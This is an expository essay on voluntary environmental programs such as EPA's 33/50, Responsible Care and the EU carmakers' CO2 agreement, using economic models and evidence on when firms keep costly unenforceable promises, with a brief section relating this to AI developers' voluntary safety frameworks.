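# Which Costly Commitments Firms Keep: Evidence from Voluntary Environmental Programs and Its Bearing on AI Developers

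## What voluntary environmental programs are and what it means to keep a commitment

In a voluntary environmental program, firms promise environmental action that no law requires. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first in 1991. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004) counted more than 50 at the federal level alone in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* In most programs, a firm that misses its goal may lose its membership but usually faces no other penalty.

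When nobody can enforce a promise, does a firm's decision to keep it depend on the cost? A common reading of the environmental record is that firms keep cheap commitments and let costly ones lapse. This is hard to test because outsiders can't easily see what a promise costs, and because "keeping" it can mean several different things.

### Three types of program

Researchers usually classify the programs by who writes the commitment. In a unilateral commitment, a firm or an industry writes its own, with little or no involvement from the regulator. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental code, is the standard example.

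In a negotiated agreement, government and industry set the terms together. Under EPA's Project XL, for example, a firm could get relief from existing rules if it showed environmental performance beyond the status quo. These agreements are slow to negotiate. Brouhle and colleagues report that the one with the chipmaker Intel took 17 months and more than 100 official meetings, and cost the firm and the government a combined $588,000. Negotiated agreements are rare in the United States and more common in Europe, where some impose financial consequences on firms that break them. Denmark gave energy-intensive firms an almost complete rebate on its green taxes if they signed an energy-efficiency agreement, and firms that did not follow through had to repay it. According to an article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, this kind of tax relief makes the word "voluntary" somewhat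 hazy.

The most common type in the United States is the public voluntary program, in which an agency designs the scheme and invites firms to join. EPA's 33/50 program, which began in 1991, is an example.

Much of the American evidence comes from three programs. In one of them, 33/50, EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The national goals were cuts of 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, from 1988 levels. According to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, companies set their own goals, and some pledged to cut by 100 percent, although Brouhle and colleagues write that EPA dictated the percentages. If companies did set their own goals, one that promised a 10 percent cut could keep its commitment and still fall far short of the national percentages.

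The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs Responsible Care, dates the program to 1988. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, dates it to October 1989. Every member of the association must adopt the program, which when King and Lenox wrote meant ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but let each firm set its own pollution levels. King and Lenox observe that a member could satisfy the clause on reducing waste with a program to use less office paper.

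EPA opened Climate Leaders, a greenhouse gas program, in February 2002. According to *Climate Change* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), members agreed to inventory their emissions, write a plan for managing that inventory, negotiate a reduction goal with EPA, and report every year. EPA closed the program on September 30, 2011. EPA's *About the Center for Corporate Climate Leadership* attributes the closure to the climate programs that states and nonprofit groups offered by then and to the start of EPA's own Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program.

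### Abatement cost

Abatement cost is what a firm pays to cut pollution, and marginal abatement cost is what it pays to cut the next unit. The marginal cost usually rises as the cuts get deeper, because a sensible manager makes the cheapest cuts first. For example, a hypothetical paint plant releases 100 tons of solvent a year and has four ways to release less.

| Step | Tons cut per year | Cost per ton | Yearly cost of the step | Yearly cost so far |
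|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal leaking valves and lids | 20 | $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Recover solvent from the rinse tanks | 20 | $300 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Burn off vapor in an incinerator | 20 | $1,500 | $30,000 | $37,000 |
| Rebuild the line for water-based paint | 20 | $8,000 | $160,000 | $197,000 |

Suppose the plant can complete only part of a step. Keeping a promise to cut 33 percent then costs $4,900 a year, for 20 tons at $50 a ton and 13 tons at $300 a ton. Cutting 50 percent costs $22,000, more than four times as much for about half again the tonnage. Cutting 80 percent costs about forty times as much as cutting 33 percent.

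Real schedules are messier, because equipment such as an incinerator can't be bought in fractions and techniques get cheaper over time. Some steps at the bottom of the schedule may even pay for themselves, since the plant doesn't have to replace solvent that never escapes. Brouhle and colleagues note that many economists are skeptical of such "win-win" cuts, asking why a firm in a competitive market would have passed them up.

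The percentage in a promise is also a poor guide to its cost. Suppose the paint plant sealed its valves in 1989 and the program starts in 1991. If the program measures progress from 1988, the 20 tons it cut by doing so count toward the goal, and a 33 percent promise costs only the $3,900 of work still to do. If the program measures from 1991, the plant starts at 80 tons and has to cut another 26.4, none of them cheap, at a cost of $15,600. The same 33 percent promise then costs four times as much.

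### What it means to keep a commitment

People often conflate four questions about a voluntary program: whether the firm joined, whether it set a goal, whether it met the goal, and whether the reduction was additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the program.

The share of firms that kept their commitments can depend heavily on which firms are counted. EPA's *33/50 Program The Final Record* (1999) reports that 1,294 of 10,167 eligible companies joined the 33/50 program. It is unclear how many of them set a goal, because the report's text counts 1,066 with measurable goals, while its table includes only 779 whose pledges EPA could calculate against the 1988 baseline. Of those 779, 593 met their pledge. So 76 percent of firms with a checkable goal kept it, while 46 percent of the firms that joined, or 6 percent of those eligible, demonstrably did. None of these percentages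 shows whether the cuts would have happened without the program, and releases of the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 15 percent between 1988 and 1990, before the program existed.

German industry offers a clearer example of a goal that was met but changed little. In 1995 its national federation promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 its member industries had already fulfilled most of the commitments. Only the cement industry had records long enough to compare with its own past performance. According to the Resources article, its fuel efficiency had improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades. On that evidence, the commitment added almost nothing to what cement makers spent on their kilns, because they would probably have made the improvements anyway. The reverse is also possible, at least in principle. A firm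 that promises to cut emissions by 50 percent, cuts them by 35, and would have cut them by 20 without the promise has broken its commitment but still reduced emissions more than it otherwise would have.

A promise costs a firm only as much as the cuts it would not have made otherwise. A promise to make a large and expensive reduction can therefore cost very little, if the firm would have made most of that reduction anyway.

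Failure has varieties too. A commitment can lapse in four ways:

- The firm misses it. In 33/50, 186 companies with calculable pledges did.
- The firm weakens it, by lowering the number, moving the deadline or changing the measure. Tox-Minus, a program that the state of Ohio began in 2007, let facilities revise their goals so long as they told the state environmental agency, as Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, describe.
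- The firm no longer reports on it. All 53 facilities in Tox-Minus sent in information on their activities in 2008, and only 42 did so for the following year.
- The firm withdraws it. One company left Climate Leaders after it realized that it did not have the resources to continue.

A tally of missed deadlines counts only the first of these. A firm that expects to miss its goal has good reason to revise it or stop reporting before the deadline, so the tally probably understates failures. But a firm that stops reporting hasn't necessarily failed. Some of the 11 Ohio facilities that stopped may have cut their emissions and not filled in the form.

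### Self-selection, comparison groups and the Toxics Release Inventory

Whether a reduction was additional depends on what the firm would have done without the program, which nobody can observe. Comparing members with firms that stayed out is an imperfect substitute, because firms choose whether to join, and members therefore differ from other firms before the program starts. Economists call the resulting bias self-selection, and it can be severe. Brouhle and colleagues report that 593 of the first 2,308 participants in Green Lights, an EPA program that encouraged companies to install efficient lighting, were companies that sell, make or install lighting products. These companies would have known about efficient lighting without EPA's help.

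Cost also affects which firms join, since a firm that already pollutes little is closer to the target and pays less to join. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008) covers 11 programs, seven of which reported the perceived cost of cutting emissions as a significant barrier to recruiting participants. If costly promises deter firms from joining, the promises researchers can study are disproportionately cheap ones, and a high rate of kept promises among members is weak evidence about whether firms would keep costly ones. But selection need not always make a program look better. King and Lenox point out that where an association cannot keep bad performers out, they may join to disguise their record.

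To estimate what members would have done without the program, researchers usually use a comparison group of similar firms or plants outside it.

Additional reduction = (members' emissions before − after) − (comparison group's emissions before − after)

If members go from 100 tons to 60 while comparable outsiders go from 100 to 75, researchers attribute 15 tons of the members' 40-ton reduction to the program. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the program, members would have followed the same path as the outsiders, and much of the work in these studies goes into showing that this assumption is plausible.

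In the Ohio study, the state had invited 100 of its top emitters to join Tox-Minus, and 44 of them did, along with nine facilities that it had not formally invited. Griffiths and colleagues estimated how likely each facility was to join, using only its characteristics from before the program. They then matched each member with a non-member that had been about equally likely to join, and compared the change in emissions across the two groups. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data, so it would miss a plant manager's zeal, for example. The results also suggest that an invitation alone produced a significant decline in emissions, whether or not the facility joined. When non-members respond to the same pressure as members, comparing the two groups understates the program's effect.

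All of this requires emissions figures for firms that never joined a program. For toxic chemicals in the United States, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database, provides such figures. Congress ordered the reporting in 1986, and EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting; Community Right-to-know* (1988) requires owners and operators of certain facilities to report each year what they release to each environmental medium, such as air or water. By the time GAO published *Toxic Substances* (1994), the inventory held data on more than 300 chemicals.

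The TRI has weaknesses. Facilities supply their own numbers and can correct them for any past year at any time, so the totals change from one edition to the next. GAO auditors found it difficult to determine whether the reported reductions were valid and permanent, partly because releases can fall when production does. A plant that makes less paint releases less solvent, even without any abatement. When EPA contacted more than 1,200 facilities about changes in their waste between 1989 and 1990, nearly 70 percent attributed at least some of the change to changes in production.

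The TRI did not cover greenhouse gases, and evaluators of the early climate programs had much less data to work with. The EPA Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in data collection and reporting in eight of the 11 programs it reviewed. It also found that none of the programs' agreements with firms included consequences for failing to report.

Abatement cost is even harder to measure. Researchers seldom observe it directly, because a firm's cost schedule is private and the firm itself may not know what its most expensive reductions would cost until it tries them. The Inspector General recommended that EPA review its analyses of reduction costs every year, and EPA expressed concern about producing them for programs that span several industries. Most studies therefore infer cost from proxies such as research spending, plant age or earlier reductions.

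Each proxy for cost can be interpreted in more than one way, so a finding that "low-cost firms kept their promises" is only as reliable as the proxy it uses. A firm that spends heavily on research may find cheaper ways to cut pollution, or it may just be rich. An old plant may be expensive to refit, or it may still have cheap fixes available, such as sealing leaking valves. A firm that has already made large reductions may have used up its cheap options, but it could equally be unusually good at cutting pollution.

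### Why the question matters for AI developers

People now ask the same question about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Many of the promises in these frameworks go further than any law requires, and their costs vary widely. Publishing a test report takes some staff time, whereas holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs could cost a company a large part of its revenue. Anyone who relies on these promises would like to know in advance which ones developers will keep, but the developers' record is only a few years old. Firms have been making and breaking voluntary environmental promises since the late 1980s. For some of those promises,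 the deadlines have passed and researchers have emissions measurements and comparison groups.

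## Economic theory of when a firm keeps a costly promise

Economists who study voluntary environmental programs have mostly asked why a firm would promise to cut pollution at all. Their answers also bear on whether it will keep the promise, because most of the expense comes after the firm has signed, when it can usually still walk away. Combined, the answers give a simple condition. A firm keeps a promise when

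c ≤ g + q·r + d·M

- c is the cost to the firm of doing what it promised, beyond what it would have spent anyway.
- g is the private gain from doing it, such as the value of solvent that no longer evaporates.
- q is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and r is what the firm would then lose in reputation.
- d is the fall in the chance of regulation that the firm's own compliance brings, and M is what that regulation would cost the firm. The regulation might be a solvent rule for a paint plant or an AI law for an AI developer.

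The condition summarizes several strands of research, most of which focus on one or two of its terms. For instance, *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere 1999) models a monopolist that improves the environmental quality of its product to build a reputation with consumers. Most of the models below are about d and M.

### A promise that lapses, and the same promise kept

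Suppose a chemical company has promised to cut its emissions, and the remaining work will cost $10 million. The work would save $2 million in materials. If the company broke its promise, there is a 50 percent chance that someone would notice and it would lose $6 million in business, so keeping the promise avoids an expected loss of $3 million. Keeping it also lowers the chance of a law that would cost the company $100 million. The reduction is only 2 percentage points, which is worth $2 million. The expected benefits total $7 million, less than the cost of the work, so the company lets the promise lapse.

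Now suppose a legislator introduces a bill and offers to drop it if the industry's emissions fall. The company's compliance then lowers the chance of a law by 6 percentage points, which is worth $6 million instead of $2 million. The benefits rise to $11 million, so the company keeps its promise even though the cost of keeping it hasn't changed. The company breaks even when d is 5 percentage points.

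| $ million | Weak threat | Strong threat | Cheaper promise, few watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise (c) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Private gain (g) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected reputation loss avoided (q·r) | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Expected regulation avoided (d·M) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total benefit | 7 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Does the firm keep it? | No | Yes | No |

The promise in the last column costs less than a third as much, but the firm still drops it because almost nobody would notice and breaking it would have little legal consequence. So the common view that firms keep cheap promises and drop costly ones should hold only among promises that are otherwise similar.

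Outsiders can rarely measure q, r or d, so they can explain any outcome after the fact by picking suitable values. The condition is therefore useful only for comparisons in which one term changes and the others stay roughly the same.

### Models of the regulatory threat

The simplest model has one firm and one regulator. Segerson and Miceli, in a 1997 working paper and in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), assumed that a legislature may impose a mandatory pollution cut if the two fail to agree on a voluntary one. A firm facing a 25 percent chance of a law that would cost it $20 million would then accept an agreement costing up to $5 million, or up to $15 million if the chance were 75 percent. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, and that a more likely law generally produces a bigger cut. Evidence that firms agree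 to equally large cuts whether or not a law is likely would count heavily against the model.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 1998 working paper published as a journal article in 2000, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett traced the threat of regulation to citizens, who must spend time and money organizing before they can lobby for a law. Firms can act first and cut pollution voluntarily by enough that citizens no longer find lobbying worth the trouble. This cut can be smaller than the one a law would have required, because citizens save the cost of fighting for the law. If organizing costs are very high, firms face no threat and cut nothing. As those costs fall, firms have to cut more. If they become very low, satisfying citizens may cost so much that firms stop trying and fight the law instead.

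Maxwell and colleagues tested their main prediction, that a greater threat induces larger voluntary cuts, on US state data for 1987 to 1992. They looked at releases of 17 toxic chemicals per dollar of shipments from the main polluting industries. They measured the threat by membership per resident in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with higher membership had lower releases, as predicted. But people who care about the environment may also choose to live in cleaner states. To allow for this, they replaced actual membership with an estimate based on other state characteristics, including education and the Republican share of the vote. That solves only part of the problem if, say, better-educated states also have newer plants.

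The model would lose support if releases generally did not fall as the threat of legislation grew. One state with strong conservation groups and dirty factories wouldn't refute it, since firms may stop trying to pre-empt a law when citizens can organize very easily.

Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding, for example because a firm has built them into its equipment. Their model therefore explains which promises firms make, and has nothing to say about which ones they break. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped this assumption. In his model a polluter signs an agreement that no court will enforce, and if it breaks the agreement, the regulator asks the legislature for a pollution limit. The polluter can lobby to weaken that limit. It keeps its promise only if

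cost of the promise ≤ δ × (cost of complying with the law + cost of lobbying)

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much the firm cares about costs that arrive later. Suppose complying with the law would cost $8 million and lobbying $2 million. A firm with a δ of 0.9 keeps promises that cost up to $9 million, and one with a δ of 0.5 only those up to $5 million. This is the keeping condition with g and r set to zero, and with a breach certain to bring the law.

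In Glachant's model, a polluter will sign any agreement, however demanding, because signing postpones the law even if the polluter intends to default, so a signature is no evidence that the firm means to comply. Effective lobbying also makes promises less reliable, because it weakens the law that is supposed to punish a breach. If firms kept costly promises equally often under strong and weak threats, Glachant's account of compliance would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

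His later article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), concludes that such agreements can be better for society than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The 2004 version reached a different conclusion about when agreements are better, so the ranking seems sensitive to how one builds the model. The logic of compliance is simpler, since a firm has less reason to keep a promise when the punishment is mild or far in the future.

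Two further papers suggest that good behavior may not bring a firm relief. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, point out that if pre-emption fails, regulators may demand more from firms that have shown themselves to be greener. Keeping a promise can then raise a firm's M. According to *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017), firms are unlikely to act if they think future rule changes could wipe out the benefits, so d also depends on whether the government keeps its side of the agreement.

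### Club models and reputation

A second family of models centers on reputation. Potoski and Prakash, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), treat a program as a club whose members pay to meet its standard and in return share a reputation that outsiders can't use. Once a firm has the label, it is tempted to skip the work, so they expect clubs to need outside audits, public disclosure and penalties. In the keeping condition, audits and disclosure raise q, while the threat of expulsion raises r. This view would be hard to defend if members of strictly audited programs performed no better than members of unaudited ones, after allowing for self-selection.

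Van 't Veld and Kotchen's *Green Clubs* (2011) adds club size to the problem. In its model, each member's reputational reward shrinks as more firms join, because the label does less to set a firm apart, but the environment benefits from more members. An industry that runs its own club will therefore tend to prefer a smaller one than the public would. When monitoring is imperfect, a club can also grow too large for its standard to be credible, and it matters whether consumers realize this. If a label stayed just as valuable to each member after most of an industry had adopted it, that would be evidence against the model.

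### Free riding

The number of member firms also affects d. Suppose a regulator looks only at an industry's total emissions, and full compliance by every firm would lower the chance of a law by 50 percentage points. The law would cost each firm $100 million, however many firms there are. With five equal firms, each contributes 10 points of the reduction. Each contributes 5 points if there are ten firms and 1 point if there are fifty.

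In the worked example the company needed a d of 5 points, so it keeps its promise in an industry of up to ten firms and drops it in a larger one. In the fifty-firm industry every company drops it, even though all of them would be better off if they all complied. Each would pay $10 million and get a reduction in risk worth $50 million. But each would get almost all of that benefit from the other 49 firms whether or not it complied itself, so each has an incentive to free ride.

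Real regulators may care about a threshold instead of a running total. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that escapes an emissions tax if it meets a collective target. In their example, each of two identical firms earns $100 and emits 10 tons, and a firm that cuts x tons loses x² dollars. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 tons to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a ton, which would make each firm cut 2 tons and leave it with $64. If both firms volunteer, each cuts 2 tons and earns $96. But if one stays out and earns $100, the other still prefers cutting all 4 tons and earning $84 to facing the tax, so in equilibrium one firm makes all the cuts.

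The same arithmetic works for ten firms that together have to cut 20 tons. The tax would cost each firm $36. If four firms volunteer, each cuts 5 tons at a cost of $25, which is less than the tax. If only three volunteer, each cuts 6.7 tons at a cost of about $44, which is more than the tax. So four firms volunteer and six free ride. The deal would collapse if any of the four left, so none of them can leave. For these four, d is 100 percentage points, and for the other six it is zero.

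Dawson and Segerson prove in general that when firms meet the target voluntarily, the only stable group of volunteers is the smallest one that can profitably meet it. A program can therefore survive free riding, but the cuts are more expensive because a few firms make deep ones while the rest make none. In the ten-firm case, the volunteers spend $100 on cuts that would have cost $40 if all ten had shared them equally.

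How far this applies outside the models is less clear. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements negotiated by trade associations. That fits the models, since a small firm barely affects the total. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, however, adding firms has an ambiguous effect, because it worsens free riding but may also reduce the voluntary cut needed to keep citizens from lobbying. Public opinion may also matter. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If complete membership has this extra effect, the last holdout has a large d even in a big industry.

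A firm can also join a program and then do little. Xepapadeas (2004) modeled the decisions to join and to comply, and found that partial membership with partial compliance can persist. To get every firm to join and comply, the regulator may need to commit in advance to legislation and inspections.

### The Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tried to separate a program's effect on metal finishers from the effect of a regulatory threat. Metal finishers plate and coat metal parts, and most are small, single-site businesses. In 1995 EPA proposed new limits on wastewater from metal products and machinery that would have covered these businesses. At the end of 1997 EPA and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program. Facilities that joined committed to seven goals by 2002, measured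 against 1992, including a 90 percent cut in organic toxic releases, a 50 percent cut in metals released to air and water, and a 25 percent cut in energy use. Members got free audits and technical help, and 550 facilities had joined by the end of the program.

The study covers 199 facilities that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, 65 of them members of the program. The program initially appears to have failed.

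| Average air emissions per facility (pounds) | 1995 | 1996 | 2003 | Change from 1995 | Change from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3,464 | 4,595 | 3,214 | −7% | −30% |
| Non-members | 9,805 | 7,964 | 4,290 | −56% | −46% |

These averages are misleading because a few very large polluters dominate the figures for non-members, and the members' cut changes from 7 percent to 30 percent depending on the starting year. Brouhle and colleagues therefore averaged two years at each end of the period. To deal with self-selection, they estimated how likely each facility was to join and used that probability in place of actual membership.

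Over the whole period, facilities that were more likely to join cut their emissions somewhat more than others, but the difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Likely joiners made smaller cuts than other facilities up to 1999–2000, at least in total air emissions, and larger cuts afterwards. EPA had proposed a stricter version of the wastewater rule in 2001, so members may have been trying to show that the program made the rule unnecessary. Brouhle and colleagues also suggest that the technical help may have taken time to take effect. Or members may have put off the work until the 2002 deadline was close.

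The threat of regulation had a much stronger statistical relationship with emissions, among both members and non-members. Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat by the share of a facility's air emissions that came from chemicals the proposed rule covered. They estimate that a facility whose share fell by 10 percentage points had total air emissions about 27 percent lower than an otherwise similar facility whose share stayed the same. They also tested whether the program worked better at facilities more exposed to the rule and found no sign that it did, so they treat the two effects as separate.

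This is weaker evidence that the threat caused the cuts than it first appears. A facility that cuts only the covered chemicals lowers both its total emissions and the covered share, so the two would move together whatever its reason for cutting. The result shows that the reductions were concentrated in the chemicals under threat. A response to the proposed rule could explain that, but so could a fall in the price of equipment that deals with those chemicals. The proposal also threatened the whole industry, so there were no unthreatened metal finishers to use as a comparison.

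There is also some evidence on cost. Facilities that polluted more in 1996 cut their pollution more over the next seven years, which Brouhle and colleagues attribute to cleaner facilities having already made the cheap reductions. Part of that pattern could be chance, because a plant with unusually high pollution in 1996 would probably have improved anyway.

EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule in 2003 because its analysis showed that the cost would close half of the independent finishing shops. So a very large M can undermine a threat, because a government may hesitate to impose a rule that would destroy much of an industry. The study also doesn't show how many members kept their promises, because the program's resource center collected that information but did not share it with EPA in a form that identified individual facilities.

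### The European carmakers' agreement

Unlike the metal finishers, who never faced the rule they feared, Europe's carmakers ended up with a law. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that new cars sold by its members in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometer by 2008. The average in 1995 had been about 185 grams, so the promise meant a cut of roughly a quarter. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said it would consider legislation if the industry fell short.

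It did fall short. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, roughly two-thirds of the way to the goal. The Commission had already announced in 2007 that it would propose a law. The resulting Regulation 443/2009 set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with a separate target for each manufacturer and fines of up to €95 per excess gram for every car sold. By 2015 the average was about 120 grams on the official laboratory test, although that test increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road.

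Free riding is one plausible explanation for the missed goal. The promise covered the association's average and did not bind any company to a share of the cut, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the work to others. But the association had only about a dozen large members, and free riding should be easiest to control in small groups. Cost is another plausible explanation, because buyers wanted larger and more powerful cars, and each further gram became harder to cut. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much each factor mattered, or how much of the 31-gram reduction would have happened anyway.

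The case does show that a credible threat may not be enough. The threatened law did arrive, but its limit did not apply in full until seven years after the carmakers' own deadline. As in Glachant's model, a punishment that far off gives a firm less reason to comply now. The Commission apparently wanted a firmer link between breach and punishment. Renée Cordes reported that it planned a framework under which it could automatically propose binding law whenever an industry failed to honor a voluntary agreement.

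### Predictions

If the keeping condition is roughly right, the evidence from other programs should show several patterns.

- Among firms that face similar pressure, those with cheaper cuts left to make keep their promises more often. If cost made no difference even then, the common reading would be wrong.
- Some expensive promises survive, mainly where the firm gains privately, where outsiders are watching, or where a law is likely and depends on the firm's behavior.
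- A stronger regulatory threat reduces pollution among members and non-members alike.
- Promises lapse when a threat disappears, even if the cost of keeping them has not changed.
- In large programs without outside checks, members do little more than similar outsiders, and small firms do least. Third-party audits should narrow the gap between what members promise and what they do.
- The number of firms that join is a poor guide to how many will comply, especially where joining is cheap and may delay a law.

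## The 33/50 program: who joined and whether emissions fell because of it

EPA's 33/50 program is an early test of some of these predictions. Releases of the chemicals it covered fell by more than EPA asked for, but economists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether the program caused any of the decline.

### What EPA asked for

The 17 chemicals included solvents such as toluene and metals such as lead and mercury. In 1988, American plants' releases of these chemicals and off-site transfers for treatment or disposal totaled 1.5 billion pounds. EPA chose the 17 because they were hazardous, industry released them in large quantities, and the agency thought firms could feasibly cut those releases (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016, *Is there Life after Death?*).

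EPA wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases in March 1991, to another 4,534 in July, and to about 2,500 more over the next three years. EPA (1999) lists 2,612 of the 10,167 eligible firms as not contacted, although Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, describe all of them as invited. Of the 7,555 companies EPA contacted, 1,287 (17 percent) joined. Among the 509 with the largest releases, 64 percent joined.

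Joining committed a company to very little. It had to file a plan for cutting its releases, but the plan didn't need a numerical goal. EPA offered technical help, certificates and a mention in its reports, and companies faced no penalty for staying out, dropping out or missing their goals. The publicity seems to have been slight. Innes and Sam found little evidence that the wider public noticed, and write that it took a researcher some effort just to get the members' names. In the keeping condition, q·r was probably small.

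### The 1988 baseline

Releases fell to half their 1988 level in 1994, a year early. But by the end of 1991, the year most companies first heard from EPA, they had already fallen 32 percent, almost reaching the 1992 goal of 33 percent.

The 1988 baseline is defensible because a later one would have penalized firms for acting early, but it also made promises easier to keep. Companies that went on to join had cut their releases by 20 percent between 1988 and 1990. A company with that record could promise a 50 percent cut and have only 37 percent of its 1990 releases left to eliminate. GAO reviewed the program in 1994 and found that 40 percent of the reductions so far had come before the program existed and that 26 percent had come from companies outside it.

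The evidence is less clear that companies joined to get credit for old cuts. Among all eligible companies, future members had cut their releases by much more by 1990 than the rest, which had cut theirs by only 7 percent. But in Innes and Sam's sample of 325 manufacturers, members had cut their releases by 18.5 percent, less than the 35.5 percent for non-members. (Innes and Sam weighted releases by toxicity, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.) After allowing for other traits, they found that companies with smaller earlier cuts were, if anything, more likely to join. *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?* (Sam, Innes and Khanna, 2006) reports that earlier studies found no statistically clear link in either direction.

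### Who joined

Arora and Cason (1995), in *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation*, found that the firms most likely to join the 33/50 program were large, had substantial releases, and operated in industries not dominated by a few companies. In a second article, *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (1996), they also found that membership was higher in industries that advertise heavily, which suggests that companies joined to appeal to customers.

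Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* and found that public recognition and the chance to avoid future legal liability and regulatory costs were strong motives for joining. Companies were more likely to join if they faced possible liability for many Superfund sites (contaminated sites under a federal cleanup law) or if a large share of their releases consisted of air pollutants that EPA was expected to regulate.

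Innes and Sam compared 165 members with 160 non-members across manufacturing.

| Average company, 1990 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Research spending | $212 million | $18 million |
| Air pollution inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Companies with an enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Superfund sites with possible liability | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Companies that sell to final consumers | 66% | 63% |

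Size explains some of these gaps, since a company with more plants gets more inspections. After allowing for size and other traits, Innes and Sam estimated that a recent enforcement action raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Companies also joined more often where the Sierra Club had more members, as the theory of pre-emption predicts. Selling to consumers made no clear difference, although Khanna and Damon had found that it did among chemical companies.

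Few of these traits are good indicators of abatement cost. Inspections, enforcement actions and Superfund liability indicate how much a company could gain by pleasing regulators, and advertising indicates how much it could gain from publicity. Research spending comes closest to measuring cost, and companies that spent more on it were somewhat more likely to join. But Innes and Sam point out that a research-intensive company might also join in the hope of prompting strict rules that would hurt its rivals.

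The age of a company's equipment is another possible proxy for cost. Sam and colleagues found no clear link between it and joining. They suggest that older equipment may be cheaper to clean up per pound of pollution but produce more pollution in total. We can therefore learn a good deal from the research on joining about the benefits companies expected, but very little about the costs.

### Fewer inspections for members

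EPA told companies that members would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention," but Innes and Sam concluded that members did get some relief. They followed 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995 and controlled for each plant's releases, compliance record and location. They estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections under the Clean Air Act by 37 percent using one statistical method and 26 percent using another. They also estimate that it had reduced the likelihood of an enforcement action, which can be anything from a notice of violation to a lawsuit, by 44 percent.

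These estimates vary a lot from year to year. The estimated effect on enforcement, for example, was large in 1992 and 1995 but too imprecise to distinguish from zero in 1993 and 1994. Inspectors may also have known things about the plants that the data don't capture, such as which managers fixed problems promptly. Still, the companies with the most to gain from lighter inspection were the most likely to join, as one would expect if they anticipated a reward.

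Innes and Sam compared members with non-members but did not separate members that met their goals from those that missed them, so any benefit they found may have been a reward for joining rather than for keeping a promise. If inspectors went easier on every member, a company could join, do nothing and still benefit. This leniency would encourage companies to keep their promises only if they expected to lose it by failing.

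### Why the raw figures mislead

Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases fell by 59.3 percent and non-members' by 42.9 percent. The program may not have caused this 16-point difference, since a trend that began before the program could produce the same gap.

Suppose two groups of plants each release 100 tons in 1990. Since 1988, Group A has been replacing old equipment and cutting its releases by 14 percent a year, while Group B has been cutting its releases by 9 percent. In 1991 every plant in Group A joins a voluntary program and carries on as before.

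| Tons released | 1988 | 1990 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (joins in 1991) | 135 | 100 | 74 | 55 | 40 |
| Group B (never joins) | 121 | 100 | 83 | 69 | 57 |

By 1996 Group A has cut its releases by 60 percent and Group B by 43 percent, close to the real figures. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives an estimated reduction of 17 tons from the program, although the program had no effect. The only sign of the error is that Group A was already cutting faster before 1991.

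The same was true of the real companies. If both groups had kept up their 1988–1990 pace, releases would have fallen between 1990 and 1996 by about 50 percent for members and about 20 percent for non-members. The gap would have been 30 points, but it was actually 16, so non-members improved on their earlier pace by more than members did. The raw gap is therefore not evidence that the program worked. The comparison doesn't show that the program backfired either, because two years is a short record and members would probably have slowed down anyway as they ran out of cheap cuts.

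EPA also compared the 17 chemicals with the others in the inventory. This comparison is better because releases of both groups had been falling at nearly the same rate, by 15 and 14 percent between 1988 and 1990. Over the next five years, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47 percent and releases of the others by 25 percent.

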